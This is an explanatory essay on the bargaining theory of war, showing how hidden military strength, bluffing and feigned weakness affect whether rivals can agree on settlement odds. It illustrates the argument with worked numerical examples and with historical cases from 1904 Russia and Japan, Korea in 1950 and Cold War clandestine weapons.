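# Revealing military strength to agree settlement odds, or keeping it secret

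## Agreeing on lottery odds when one side's strength is secret

Rivals sometimes want a thing they cannot share, such as a throne or a strait that only one navy can control. They can fight for it, or they can avoid the losses of war by drawing lots, with odds that match each side's chance of winning the fight. To set those odds, both sides need a rough idea of who would win, and military secrecy makes this harder. A state with a hidden army or an unknown weapon is stronger than its rival believes, so the rival offers it poor odds. If the state reveals the secret to get better odds, the rival may work out how to counter the army or weapon.

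Political scientists and economists study this dilemma as part of their work on war as a form of bargaining. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful outcome should leave both sides better off, yet they often fail to reach one. One of the oldest explanations is uncertainty about the rival. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) traces this explanation to Thucydides, who put fear among the main causes of the war between Athens and Sparta. Secret strength is an especially difficult case because revealing it would settle the disagreement about the odds, but keeping it secret helps in battle. The same problem arises outside war whenever a method works best on people who don't know about it, such as exploiting an unrepaired flaw in a rival's software.

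### Why a lottery can stand in for a fight

The rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The costs of fighting are c_A for A and c_B for B, as fractions of the prize's value, so c_A = 0.1 means that A would give up a tenth of the prize to avoid the fighting itself. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

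A settlement lottery is a binding draw that gives A the whole prize with probability q and gives it to B otherwise. It is worth q to A and 1 − q to B. A will take it over war if q is at least p − c_A. B will take it if 1 − q is at least 1 − p − c_B, which is another way of writing that q is at most p + c_B. So if both sides agree on p, the settlement odds that suit them both are all those with

p − c_A ≤ q ≤ p + c_B.

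The range exists as long as fighting is costly for at least one side. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, and its position depends on p. If A would win four wars in five and each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A would reject a coin toss, because the toss is worth 0.5 to A and war is worth 0.7. With those costs, both sides would accept a coin toss only if A's chance of winning were between 0.4 and 0.6.

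The formula comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), on which much of the later work builds. He derived it for a prize that states can divide, so his version uses a share of territory in place of the lottery's chance of winning everything. He also had to assume that leaders do not enjoy gambling, since a leader who does might prefer an all-or-nothing war to a safe half. A lottery does not need this assumption. War and the draw both end with either A or B holding everything, so a leader who enjoys gambling has no reason on that account to prefer one to the other.

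Fearon thought that few prizes are truly indivisible. States can pay each other or trade a concession on one issue for one on another, and if an issue has only two possible outcomes, they can take turns or draw lots. He gives the example of Sicilian Mafia bosses, who apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to distribute construction contracts among the families. Governments are less flexible. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that doubtless nobody thought of letting the two candidates alternate, which domestic convention ruled out.

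Enforcement is a harder obstacle than convention. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but the two sides lack a way to bind themselves to one. Suppose the A that would win four wars in five agrees to a draw at q = 0.8 and loses. It can now go home with nothing or start the war it could have started the day before, which is still worth 0.7. Unless someone or something enforces the result, A will fight, and B, foreseeing this, has no reason to take part in the draw. The word "binding" in the definition is therefore a strong assumption. Even if both sides will honour the result, they still have to agree on the odds.

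### What a secret does to the odds

When A knows something that affects the outcome of a war and B does not, a single probability p is no longer enough. Let p_s be A's chance of winning if B doesn't know the secret, p_B the chance B gives A of winning before A has told it anything, and p_r A's chance of winning after B has learned the secret and adapted to it. The exposure loss is p_s − p_r, the amount by which A's chance of winning falls because B knows the secret.

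If A keeps quiet, it will hold out for odds of at least p_s − c_A, while B will offer at most p_B + c_B. They can agree only if

p_s − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B.

The two sides can still agree on a peaceful settlement if their estimates of A's chances differ by no more than their combined losses from war. A small secret therefore doesn't prevent peace, and neither does a fairly large one if war would be ruinous. Peace is at risk when the secret is large and war would do little damage.

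In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and come from no source, p_s is 0.8, p_B is 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. A wants at least 0.7, but B offers at most 0.5. The gap between p_s and p_B is 0.4, twice the two sides' joint costs, so they reach no deal and fight. The war is worth 0.7 to A. B thinks the war is worth 0.5 to B, but its true value to B is 0.1.

Suppose instead that A can show B the secret in a way that leaves no doubt. Both sides then agree on p_r, and both would accept any odds from p_r − 0.1 to p_r + 0.1. If they settle in the middle, at q = p_r, A has to compare p_r with the 0.7 it can get by saying nothing and fighting.

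| p_r | Exposure loss | Odds that suit both once B knows | A expects from disclosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.75 | A discloses and they settle |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.65 | A discloses only if the terms come first |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | A keeps the secret and fights |

At p_r = 0.75, keeping its strength secret would help A only slightly in battle, so A does better by revealing it. A gets 0.05 more than it would from war, and B gets 0.25 instead of 0.1.

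At p_r = 0.65, the two sides fail to agree on odds between 0.70 and 0.75, although both would prefer those odds to war, even if B knew A's strength. Once B knows A's strength, it has no reason to offer them, because it can settle at 0.65 or push for less. A foresees this and stays silent, unless something binds B to odds of at least 0.70 before B sees the secret.

The worst case is p_r = 0.5, where an informed B offers at most 0.6 and A wants 0.7. A lottery at 0.7 would leave B with 0.3, three times what it will get from the war they end up fighting. But B cannot learn how bad that war would be without also learning how to fight it better. Once B knows, fighting is worth 0.4 to it, so it rejects the 0.3. They therefore fight a war that both would have traded for a lottery if they could have discussed it without changing how B would fight.

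The example generalises. If the two sides split the range evenly, A does better by disclosing as long as the exposure loss is less than half their joint costs, here 0.1. If the loss is between half and all of the joint costs, acceptable odds exist, but A cannot count on getting them. If it exceeds the joint costs, no odds are acceptable to both sides while B remains free to fight using what it has learned. None of these thresholds depends on p_B, so the size of B's error affects whether the two sides need a disclosure at all, but whether A can make one without ending up worse off depends on the exposure loss.

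### What B can read into a refusal

In this example, B puts A's chance of winning a war at 0.4 and doesn't revise that estimate when A turns down B's offer. A more thoughtful B would ask why A is so keen to fight a war that, by B's estimate, A should expect to lose.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, used that idea to challenge the historian Geoffrey Blainey's well-known theory that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength and each is hopeful about its chances. They replied that if both sides are willing to fight, each should infer from the other's willingness that it has underrated its opponent or overrated itself, and those inferences lead to a settlement. In the class of models they studied, where war occurs only if both sides prefer it and both know it is wasteful, optimism never produces a war between rational players.

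In the worked example, suppose B's 0.4 is an average over two types of A, meaning versions of A that B cannot tell apart. With probability one third, A is strong and would win with probability 0.8. With probability two thirds, it is weak and would win with probability 0.2. B offers 0.5 and A refuses. War is worth only 0.1 to a weak A, which should therefore have accepted, so the refusal seems to prove that A is strong and that B should raise its offer to 0.7. But if B raises its offer to everyone who refuses, a weak A will bluff by refusing too, since it loses nothing by doing so and gets 0.7. B then can't infer from a refusal that A is strong.

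If B can make one final offer, it does best to offer 0.1 and accept a one-in-three chance of war. Either type of A would accept 0.7, but that would leave B with only 0.3. An offer of 0.1 is just enough for the weak type. It gives B 0.9 two times in three, and one time in three it leads to a war against a strong A that is worth 0.1 to B, for an average of about 0.63. War can therefore happen without either side making a mistake. Once A refuses, B knows that A is strong, but it still can't make a second offer, because a weak A that expected one would have refused the first offer too.

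Political scientists call B's gamble the risk-return trade-off, and Slantchev and Tarar (2011) used it to answer the objection in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*. They also criticized the 2007 models for letting one side impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war. That criticism seems right, at least for a state that can launch a surprise attack, because it needs nobody's consent to do so. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then studied models in which either side can start the war, and found that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. By then both camps accepted that rational states can fight because of what they do not know, but they disagreed about whether to call the cause optimism.

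Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, worked out whether any procedure, such as one with a mediator or several rounds of offers, could remove the risk. They used the revelation principle, a theorem that the outcome of any procedure matches that of a much simpler one in which each side reports its type and has no reason to lie. A proof that no procedure of this simpler kind guarantees peace therefore applies to every procedure.

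The rest of the argument is short. If a procedure never ends in war, every type must expect the same settlement from it, because a type with worse terms would otherwise copy whatever the type with better terms had said. The strongest type will not accept less than its war is worth. So every type, down to the feeblest, must get what the strongest could win by fighting, and the other side has to find that bearable on average. When only one side has a secret, that is possible only if the joint costs of war are at least as large as the gap between the strongest type's chance of winning and the average chance. In the example the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the joint costs come to 0.2, so no procedure can promise peace so long as each side may reject the result and fight. This is the inequality from before, with p_s now standing for the strongest that A might be. (Fey and Ramsay's prize is divisible,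 but swap a share for an equal chance and nothing changes.)

Fey and Ramsay also show that an outsider can sometimes secure peace by adding enough to the pot to close the gap. In the example, this would take a fifth of the value of the prize. They also show that secrecy about strength is a greater obstacle to peace than secrecy about how much each side minds fighting. If both sides know p and only the latter is secret, they can set q = p, which every type on either side prefers to war.

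If private information about strength mattered much in real crises, leaders would sometimes conclude from an enemy's refusal to back down that it is stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote that he did not know "a single clear instance" of such reasoning about military strength in any international crisis, although leaders revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight all the time. He suspected that people's limited ability to think through a complicated war might explain more of their disagreements about strength than secrets do. If so, a B that keeps believing in 0.4 may be closer to a real government than one that revises its estimate by careful inference.

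### Two reasons to mislead a rival

Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain war. Two rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, and both would gain from pooling what they know, since with a shared estimate they could see the range of acceptable bargains. He says states fail to do this because they have incentives to misrepresent what they know. Of the several incentives he lists, the two that matter most for lottery odds have opposite effects.

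One is the incentive to bluff. A state may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight in order to deter a challenge or win a concession. In a small model by Fearon, one state is about to make a demand, and the other, which alone knows how much a war would harm it, may first announce anything it likes. Fearon showed that if making the announcement carries no penalty, it affects neither the demand nor the risk of war. (The proof leaves aside cases in which the demanding state picks its demand at random.) The reason is the same one that spoiled B's inference. If some statement brought a smaller demand, every type of speaker would make it, and the listener would stop paying attention.

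To be believed, a state has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would hesitate to do. It can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign an alliance, or stake its leaders' political future on standing firm. Many of these signals are convincing because they bring war closer, so a strong state may have to run a real risk of war to prove that it is not bluffing. Without such a signal, honest statements tend not to be believed. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

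The other incentive is to protect a military secret. A state may hide its capabilities because revealing them would help its enemy prepare or would spoil a first strike. It then tolerates poor offers in negotiations to improve its prospects in war. A state that goes further and deliberately appears weak is feigning weakness. Fearon was more tentative about this incentive than about bluffing. He conceded that "the theoretical logic has not been worked out", and claimed only that concealment could plausibly explain some disagreements about relative power.

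Bluffs and real secrets call for different remedies. A bluffer is trying to raise p_B above its true value, and an inspection prevents that. For a state with a real secret, p_B is too low and an inspection would correct it, but the state fears the drop from p_s to p_r that would follow. Better verification therefore helps a strong state that nobody believes, but not one that would lose too much if its rival learned the details.

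### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of a war over hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War. Through 1903 the two governments exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers made no real compromise because they believed that Russia would almost certainly win a war, that Japan knew this, and that Japan would therefore have to settle for less. They were not eager to fight in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion of resources to the wrong theatre. Most European observers also expected Russia to win. But at the imperial council in Tokyo that decided for war on 4 February 1904, the chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately.

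In the terms used above, Japan is A, with a p_s of about 0.5. Fearon reports no figure for Russian confidence, but "almost certainly" puts p_B not far above zero. No odds could have suited both unless the war was going to cost the two empires something near half the value of what they were fighting over. (Korea and Manchuria were divisible, at least on a map, so shares could have done the work of a lottery. The same inequality applies to shares.)

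Fearon argues that the disagreement came in substantial part from things that only the Japanese knew. Their intelligence service was far better than Russia's and had given them a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which they used to build an offensive plan. They also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army, which Europeans had hardly seen fight. Almost all the historians who have studied the case closely, he adds, agree that Japan was willing to compromise if Russia would. Japan therefore had a motive to inform the Russians, but it did not, and Fearon gives two reasons. The Russians would have had no grounds to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

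Those reasons apply to different parts of the secret. Revealing the plan would have caused a large exposure loss, because the fifty-fifty estimate held only if the attack began at once, and such an attack could not succeed against a warned enemy. Revealing the quality of the army would have lost Japan less, since Russia could not have undone ten years of Japanese training by hearing about it. The difficulty was proving that quality, but foreigners could learn the truth. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, judged its forces much more accurately than the other powers did. Japan could conceivably have shown the Russians its army, kept the plan secret, and moved their estimate part of the way toward its own.

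There is little evidence of what Japanese leaders thought about disclosure. Fearon calls it unthinkable for them to have told the Russians, but he cites no document in which they consider the idea and reject it. Ian Nish, a historian of the war's origins whom Fearon quotes, writes that many Russians derided the Japanese military, and that this may have come from a deliberate Japanese policy of secrecy. It may also have come from contempt, which could have led the Russian government to dismiss much of the evidence of Japan's strength.

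The Russians understood Japan's strength better after some months of fighting than they had in February 1904. Such learning limits how much secrecy can explain. Powell points out that hidden strength may account for the early phase of a conflict but explains long ones poorly, because after a few years both sides in a civil war usually have a fair idea of each other's capabilities and tactics. Learning more about an adversary can also lead to war. By the summer of 1939, Britain was more certain than before of what kind of adversary Hitler was, and that it was unwilling to give him what would satisfy him.

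### Why silence should give the weak away

In the theorem about bargaining procedures, a weak state can always say what a strong state says. If the strong state can instead prove its strength with a verifiable disclosure, the weak state can no longer copy it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both worked out the consequences for sellers and buyers in 1981. In their models, the seller knows the product's quality and can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Buyers who understand this assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet, so nearly every seller discloses.

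Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose, again only for illustration, that A's chance of winning could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely, and that A can prove which it is at no loss. If B learned nothing from A's silence, it would assume that a silent A had the average chance, 0.5. An A with 0.6 or 0.8 does better by proving its strength, so it does. Only an A with 0.2 or 0.4 would then stay silent, so B lowers its estimate for a silent A to their average, 0.3. An A with 0.4 now does better by proving its strength too. B can therefore be certain that an A that still stays silent has a chance of 0.2.

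B ends up knowing A's strength in every case, even when A stays silent. Both sides then agree on p, so they have no disagreement left to fight over, and both accept any odds from p − c_A to p + c_B. In the earlier example with one strong type and one weak type, the strong A proves that its p is 0.8 and settles between 0.7 and 0.9. The weak A stays silent, B infers that it is weak, and they settle between 0.1 and 0.3. Because both types settle, they avoid the one-in-three risk of war that B was willing to take.

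So if states can show their strength without losing anything by it, secrets should not cause wars between rational rivals. This prediction requires B to know that A has something it could show, and to be sceptical enough to treat silence as a sign of weakness. The proof must also be impossible to fake, and p_r must equal p_s or come close.

A small exposure loss does not stop the unravelling. With p_r at 0.75, the strong A still prefers to disclose, so silence still shows that A is weak. With p_r at 0.5, the strong A would rather fight with its secret intact, and the unravelling never starts because it has to start with the strongest. Strong and weak alike then stay silent, B returns to its average estimate of 0.4, and a weak A can pass for a strong one that is hiding something. The political scientist David Lindsey has built a model of war in which both types conceal. States rarely publicise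 their war plans, as Fearon notes, and governments seem to understand that a rival's silence doesn't mean it has no plan.

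## Korea 1950: China hides an army and gives up deterrence

In late September 1950 the American government had to judge whether China would stay out of a war that was about to reach its border. North Korea had invaded South Korea in June and come close to driving the United Nations force, most of it American and South Korean, off the peninsula. On 15 September the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the North Korean army collapsed. The original plan was to stop at the old border, the 38th parallel. Now MacArthur could advance to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and only China or the Soviet Union could stop him from unifying Korea under the Southern government.

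China is A, the United States is B, and the prize is North Korea. Armies can halt at a line on a map, so the two sides can again divide the territory instead of holding a lottery for it.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, lists the signs of a coming Chinese intervention that Washington looked for and did not find. China had not sent a large force across the Yalu, prepared Beijing for air raids, or mobilised its economy and manpower. Nor had it intervened just after Inchon, when doing so made the most military sense. It issued threats in its newspapers and through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, whom the Americans distrusted, but these left room for retreat. At one point the Chinese indicated that South Korean troops could cross the parallel as long as American troops did not. The American government decided that the risk was small and sent its troops north in October.

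### An army on mountain roads

Chinese divisions began crossing the Yalu in the middle of that month. They took roundabout mountain roads and hid themselves, their animals and their equipment under camouflage during the day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft passed over, and officers could immediately shoot anyone who moved.

The armies also used false names. According to *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the war, the "54th Unit" was the 38th Army, and a "battalion" was a division of about 10,000 men. American intelligence officers first took these units for token forces and later for single divisions, but each was an army of three or more divisions. The Chinese government maintained that all its soldiers in Korea were volunteers.

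Chinese prisoners revealed some of the truth anyway. South Korean troops captured the first Chinese soldier on 25 October, and by 23 November the Eighth Army, the main American force in the west, had taken 96 Chinese prisoners. Their accounts placed six Chinese armies in Korea, or about 180,000 men at full strength. Interrogators tried a lie detector on three early prisoners, but the intelligence staff still did not believe the prisoners' accounts of large forces. The staff estimated that about 60,000 Chinese troops were in Korea, and the field reports that reached Washington ranged from 46,700 to 70,000.

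After their first attacks, the Chinese withdrew behind a screen of North Korean soldiers, and the Americans worried less over the next two weeks. Many staff officers decided that China only wanted to protect the power plants near the Yalu. On 24 November, MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive, with more than 400,000 troops. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers were already in North Korea, and their counterattack shattered the offensive.

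### What a visible army might have done

The economist Thomas Schelling found this hard to explain. In a footnote to *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Slantchev quotes, he suggested that if China had entered early and openly, the United Nations force might have been content to stop around Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, rather than fight a second war for the rest of North Korea. Instead, he wrote, China chose a surprise attack, with "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

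American orders support Schelling, at least for September. The policy President Truman approved that month allowed operations north of the parallel only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered North Korea and neither government had announced it would send one. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff loosened this condition and told MacArthur to continue even if he met major Chinese units, provided he had a reasonable chance of success. A Chinese army would therefore have deterred the Americans best if it had appeared in September, when China had not yet decided to send one.

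The exposure loss was also large, because the United Nations force controlled the air and could have destroyed Chinese columns on open roads before they reached the front. A better-informed American government might also have sent more troops. Slantchev points out, however, that the advantage of surprise alone doesn't explain the secrecy. A state that would rather deter than fight should still want its army seen, unless hiding it somehow benefits the state even when a deal is possible. He built a model to find out when hiding has that benefit.

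### Making a weak state's demand

In the model, A knows whether it is strong or weak and makes a single demand for a share of the prize. If B accepts, the crisis ends. If B rejects the demand, it decides whether to arm (mobilise extra forces at a cost to itself), and then the two sides fight.

Arming is worthwhile for B only if A is strong. After rejecting A's demand, B therefore arms only if it thinks A is likely enough to be strong, which it judges mainly from the size of the demand. A large demand suggests strength, so if B refuses it, A faces an opponent that has armed. A small demand gets A worse terms but makes B less likely to arm.

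In the earlier example, A has a one-third chance of being strong. A strong A beats an unprepared B with probability 0.8, and a weak A does so with probability 0.2. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose, again only for illustration, that arming lowers B's payoff by a further 0.08, and that it cuts a strong A's chance of winning to 0.6 and a weak A's to 0.15. Arming then raises B's chance of winning by 0.20 against a strong A and by 0.05 against a weak one, so it breaks even when B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A is strong.

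Slantchev's formulas give the following equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing what it does.

| | Modest demand: 0.42 | Large demand: 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Every weak A, and a strong A half the time | A strong A the other half of the time |
| B's belief that A is strong | 1 in 5 | Certain |
| How often B rejects it | 1 time in 3 | 20 times in 21 |
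| Does B arm after rejecting? | No | Yes |
| Strong A gets if B accepts | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Strong A gets if they fight | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A strong A expects about 0.51 from either demand, so it is willing to make either. But it does not want B to accept the modest one, because A would then get 0.42, less than the 0.50 it could get by fighting a fully prepared B. A asks for so little because B may refuse and then fight unprepared, which is worth 0.70 to A. Slantchev calls this luring the opponent into war.

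The lure works only if several conditions hold. B must be suspicious enough at the start to arm if it learned nothing from the demand, which here means putting the chance that A is strong above one in five. The losses from war must be small enough that a strong A would rather fight a prepared opponent than accept the modest terms. Weak states must also keep making the same demand, or it would no longer disguise a strong one. In the example, B must refuse the demand between two times in seven and three times in eight. A weak A would retreat to a demand of 0.30, which B always accepts, if B refused more often than that, and a strong A would no longer find the trick worthwhile if B refused less often.

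If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the modest demand would rise to 0.52 and B could accept it every time. A strong A would still make that demand half the time, but it would do so to get a smaller, safe settlement. So a strong A feigns weakness to bring about war when the losses from fighting are small compared with what surprise can win, but may otherwise do it to settle safely.

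A modest demand lowers B's estimate of the chance that A is strong, but only from one in three to one in five. B is right to leave its extra forces at home four times out of five. The other time, A is strong and B may be caught unprepared, as the Eighth Army was.

Counterintuitively, strong states feign weakness less often when surprise becomes more valuable. If a strong A's chance of beating an unprepared B rises from 0.80 to 0.85, A feigns weakness about 35 per cent of the time instead of half. B now has more to lose from being caught unprepared, so it arms at a lower level of suspicion, and A has to feign less often to keep B's suspicion below that level.

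In Slantchev's account, China could have openly demanded that all United Nations forces stay south of the 38th parallel, but this would have alerted the Americans if they meant to go north anyway. By asking only that American troops stay south, China kept some chance of a deal and a good chance of surprise.

The match depends on the simpler version of Slantchev's model. In a second version, where both sides choose how much effort to put into the war, a strong A still does better when B thinks it weak, but the lure disappears because weak states will not risk a refusal in the cases where a strong state would want one. Slantchev suspects that this comes from the particular formula he used to turn effort into a chance of winning. He may be right, but the second version has trouble producing what happened in Korea, where an unprepared opponent turned down modest terms and ended up fighting a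 strong state.

### If strength could be proved

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, objects that Slantchev's model produces war only because the strong side has no way to prove its strength. If a strong A could attach convincing proof to its demand without losing anything by doing so, B would always accept a demand of 0.78. A strong A expects only 0.51 from pretending to be weak, so it would disclose its strength. The unravelling described earlier would then occur, and there would be no war.

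Lindsey thinks such proofs are common in military history. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender and saw no reason to believe the latest claim of overwhelming force, so he asked to see the army for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

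This criticism of the model seems right, but it fits Korea less well, because China could have given credible proof of its strength by marching its army by day, in view of reconnaissance aircraft. Wilder was surrounded and could do nothing with what he had counted, whereas the American air force could have bombed the troops it saw.

The objection also has limits in theory, because disclosure gives B a chance to prepare. In the example, a strong A gets 0.78 from a demand backed by proof and 0.70 from an attack certain to catch B unprepared, so it prefers to prove its strength. But if surprise raised A's chance of winning by more than 0.28, the sum of both sides' war costs and B's cost of arming, a strong A that was sure of surprising B would keep quiet even if it had perfect proof. Lindsey's own model of war relies on such gains from surprise.

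China might have tried a partial disclosure by displaying its troops on its own side of the Yalu, but the Americans had in effect already seen them. By mid-October China had massed more than 400,000 soldiers in Manchuria, the region north of the river, and the Eighth Army's daily reports repeatedly mentioned the potential threat from there. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East*, from October 1950, rated the Chinese ground forces able to intervene but noted that they lacked the necessary air and naval support. The Americans did not know how many of these soldiers had crossed, or whether China meant to use them. Slantchev counts the will to fight as part of strength, which is reasonable because a large army may never be used. But his "strong" China therefore has two secrets, one about its troops and one about its intentions, and warnings could reveal its intentions without giving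 away the secret about its troops.

### Whether China meant to deter

Some historians think China did try to reveal its intentions and the Americans failed to listen. On 3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier and foreign minister, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. A few days before the first Chinese divisions entered Korea, his ministry publicly declared that the Chinese people "cannot stand idly by". Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand* reproduces the statement from another Army history. The Atlantic Council counts Zhou's warning among five moments in 1950 when Americans misjudged the danger, and blames biases in officials' thinking and in how their organisations worked.

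But the warnings had some effect. Ovodenko (2007) found that senior officials, including Truman, grew more worried as the Chinese messages became more frequent and direct. They still went ahead, perhaps because they thought little of the Chinese army and a warning about intentions did not change that. In mid-October MacArthur assured Truman that if the Chinese tried to intervene, "there would be the greatest slaughter" of Chinese troops.

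The historian Chen Jian argues instead that China's leaders wanted the war. If so, their secrecy needs no special explanation, since they had no interest in a deal they could have won by showing their army. Slantchev doubts this, and much of what Mao Zedong did in early October is hard to reconcile with Chen's view. At about the time of Zhou's warning, Mao told Moscow that China would not send troops. On 11 October Zhou met Stalin on the Black Sea and agreed that China would stay out, though Mao reversed that decision within days.

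The best explanation for China's vague threats seems to be that it had not made up its mind. In early October it had little firm resolve to hide, and the Americans were partly right about what they saw. Slantchev concedes that by the time Mao decided, the United States may have been impossible to deter unless the Soviet Union openly joined in. If so, China lost little by hiding its army after that, because revealing it would not have stopped the advance. Slantchev's model then applies best to a shorter period than Schelling's puzzle suggests, perhaps only the days around the decision.

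China did deceive its enemy in November, whatever it had wanted in September. On 6 November the CIA judged that China kept "full freedom of action" in Korea, so Washington knew that a larger intervention was possible. But ten days later, according to Korean War Online, MacArthur received a report of probably twelve Chinese divisions, or up to 120,000 men, which was well under half of the force that attacked him.

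The Americans expected to slaughter any Chinese force that intervened, so they put p_B, China's chance of holding on to North Korea by force, close to zero and saw no need for a settlement that left any of it in Communist hands. China's real chance was far better, if only because the Americans did not know about the army it had hidden. The fighting stopped in 1953 on a line near the 38th parallel, roughly where the United Nations force had stood when Washington was deciding whether to go further. An outcome is weak evidence of the odds beforehand, but both governments could have had a similar division in September 1950 without fighting each other.

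### Secret alliances

Slantchev suggests that the same logic explains why states sign defensive alliances in secret. An alliance cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, but publishing the treaty gives the rival a reason to arm or find allies of its own. A state may therefore accept a greater risk of attack so that, if attacked, it has help the attacker did not expect.

*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, uses secret alliances to study hidden strength statistically. Treaties are easier to study than hidden armies because they have signatories and dates, so researchers can later work out which allies a rival did not know about. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects. They concluded that mutual optimism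 is a significant factor in conflict.

Two such treaties can prevent a settlement that would be possible with only one. In a simple example, two states look evenly matched, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and each has a secret ally that raises its chance of winning by 0.15. If only one had such an ally, their estimates would differ by 0.15, less than their joint losses of 0.2, and they could still agree on odds. When both have one, A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.35. This gap of 0.3 exceeds their joint losses, so no odds suit both, although the true balance is still even.

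A link between secret alliances and conflict does not prove that the secrecy caused the fighting. States that already expect a war have good reason to seek allies and hide them, and researchers can count only the treaties that later came to light. The link also would not show that states were feigning weakness as China did, because an unknown ally can cause a disagreement about the odds even if no state makes modest demands to look weak.

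Signatories can also choose to reveal a secret treaty later. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. Lindsey quotes the political scientist Patricia Weitsman, who judged that this compelled Russia to accept his terms.

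## The Cold War: when the United States revealed secret weapons and when it did not

Bismarck lost little by showing the Russian ambassador his treaty, because the disclosure did not weaken the Austrian army. But some weapons and methods stop working once the enemy learns about them. The United States developed several of these for use against the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It kept some secret and deliberately let the Soviets learn about parts of others.

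Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for military capabilities that rely on a weakness the enemy could repair, such as a noisy submarine or a flaw in its software. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but the exposure loss of a clandestine capability can be as large as everything it adds to a state's chance of winning.

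A secret of this kind doesn't help its owner in bargaining, because if B has never heard of the weapon, it makes the same offer it would make to a rival without one. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said that "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) quotes him and adds a Soviet example. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if the Americans attack, but hasn't yet told them about it. The real Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr to ensure nuclear retaliation, and it also didn't disclose the system for some time.

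Secrecy can even keep A's own leaders from knowing how strong A is. Green and Long write that many participants in classified American war games have no access to the most secret programmes and must trust that the weapons exist and will work. One war-gamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Negotiators who don't know about a weapon won't ask for the better odds it would justify.

Telling B that the weapon exists is unlikely to convince it, since a bluffer could say the same. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might help B find the flaw.

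### Which secrets a state can afford to show

Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argued that in a long peacetime rivalry this depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how well the rival could respond. Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode, that a state will keep its only means of doing something important secret, especially if the rival could fix the weakness quickly. It can reveal one method among many if the rival would need years to fix the weakness.

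Both conditions affect the exposure loss, which is roughly the advantage A would lose if B repaired the weakness, multiplied by the chance that B repairs it in time. Suppose A would lose 0.4 if it has no other capability of this kind, but 0.1 if it has others that work nearly as well. Suppose also that B repairs an easy weakness in time with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.2.

| Exposure loss | Easy for B to repair | Hard for B to repair |
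|---|---|---|
| A's only way to do it | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| One of several ways | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In the earlier example, where each side would lose 0.1 by going to war and they split the range of acceptable odds evenly, A does better by disclosing if the exposure loss is below 0.1. A should then hide a capability only if A cannot replace it and B can easily counter it. With other numbers, disclosing could be better or worse in the two middle cases, which Long also calls mixed.

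Having several methods also lets A reveal one and keep the others secret. If A has three secret ways to find B's submarines, showing B one proves that A can find the submarines and gives B a better idea of A's strength. B may defeat that method, but A still has the other two.

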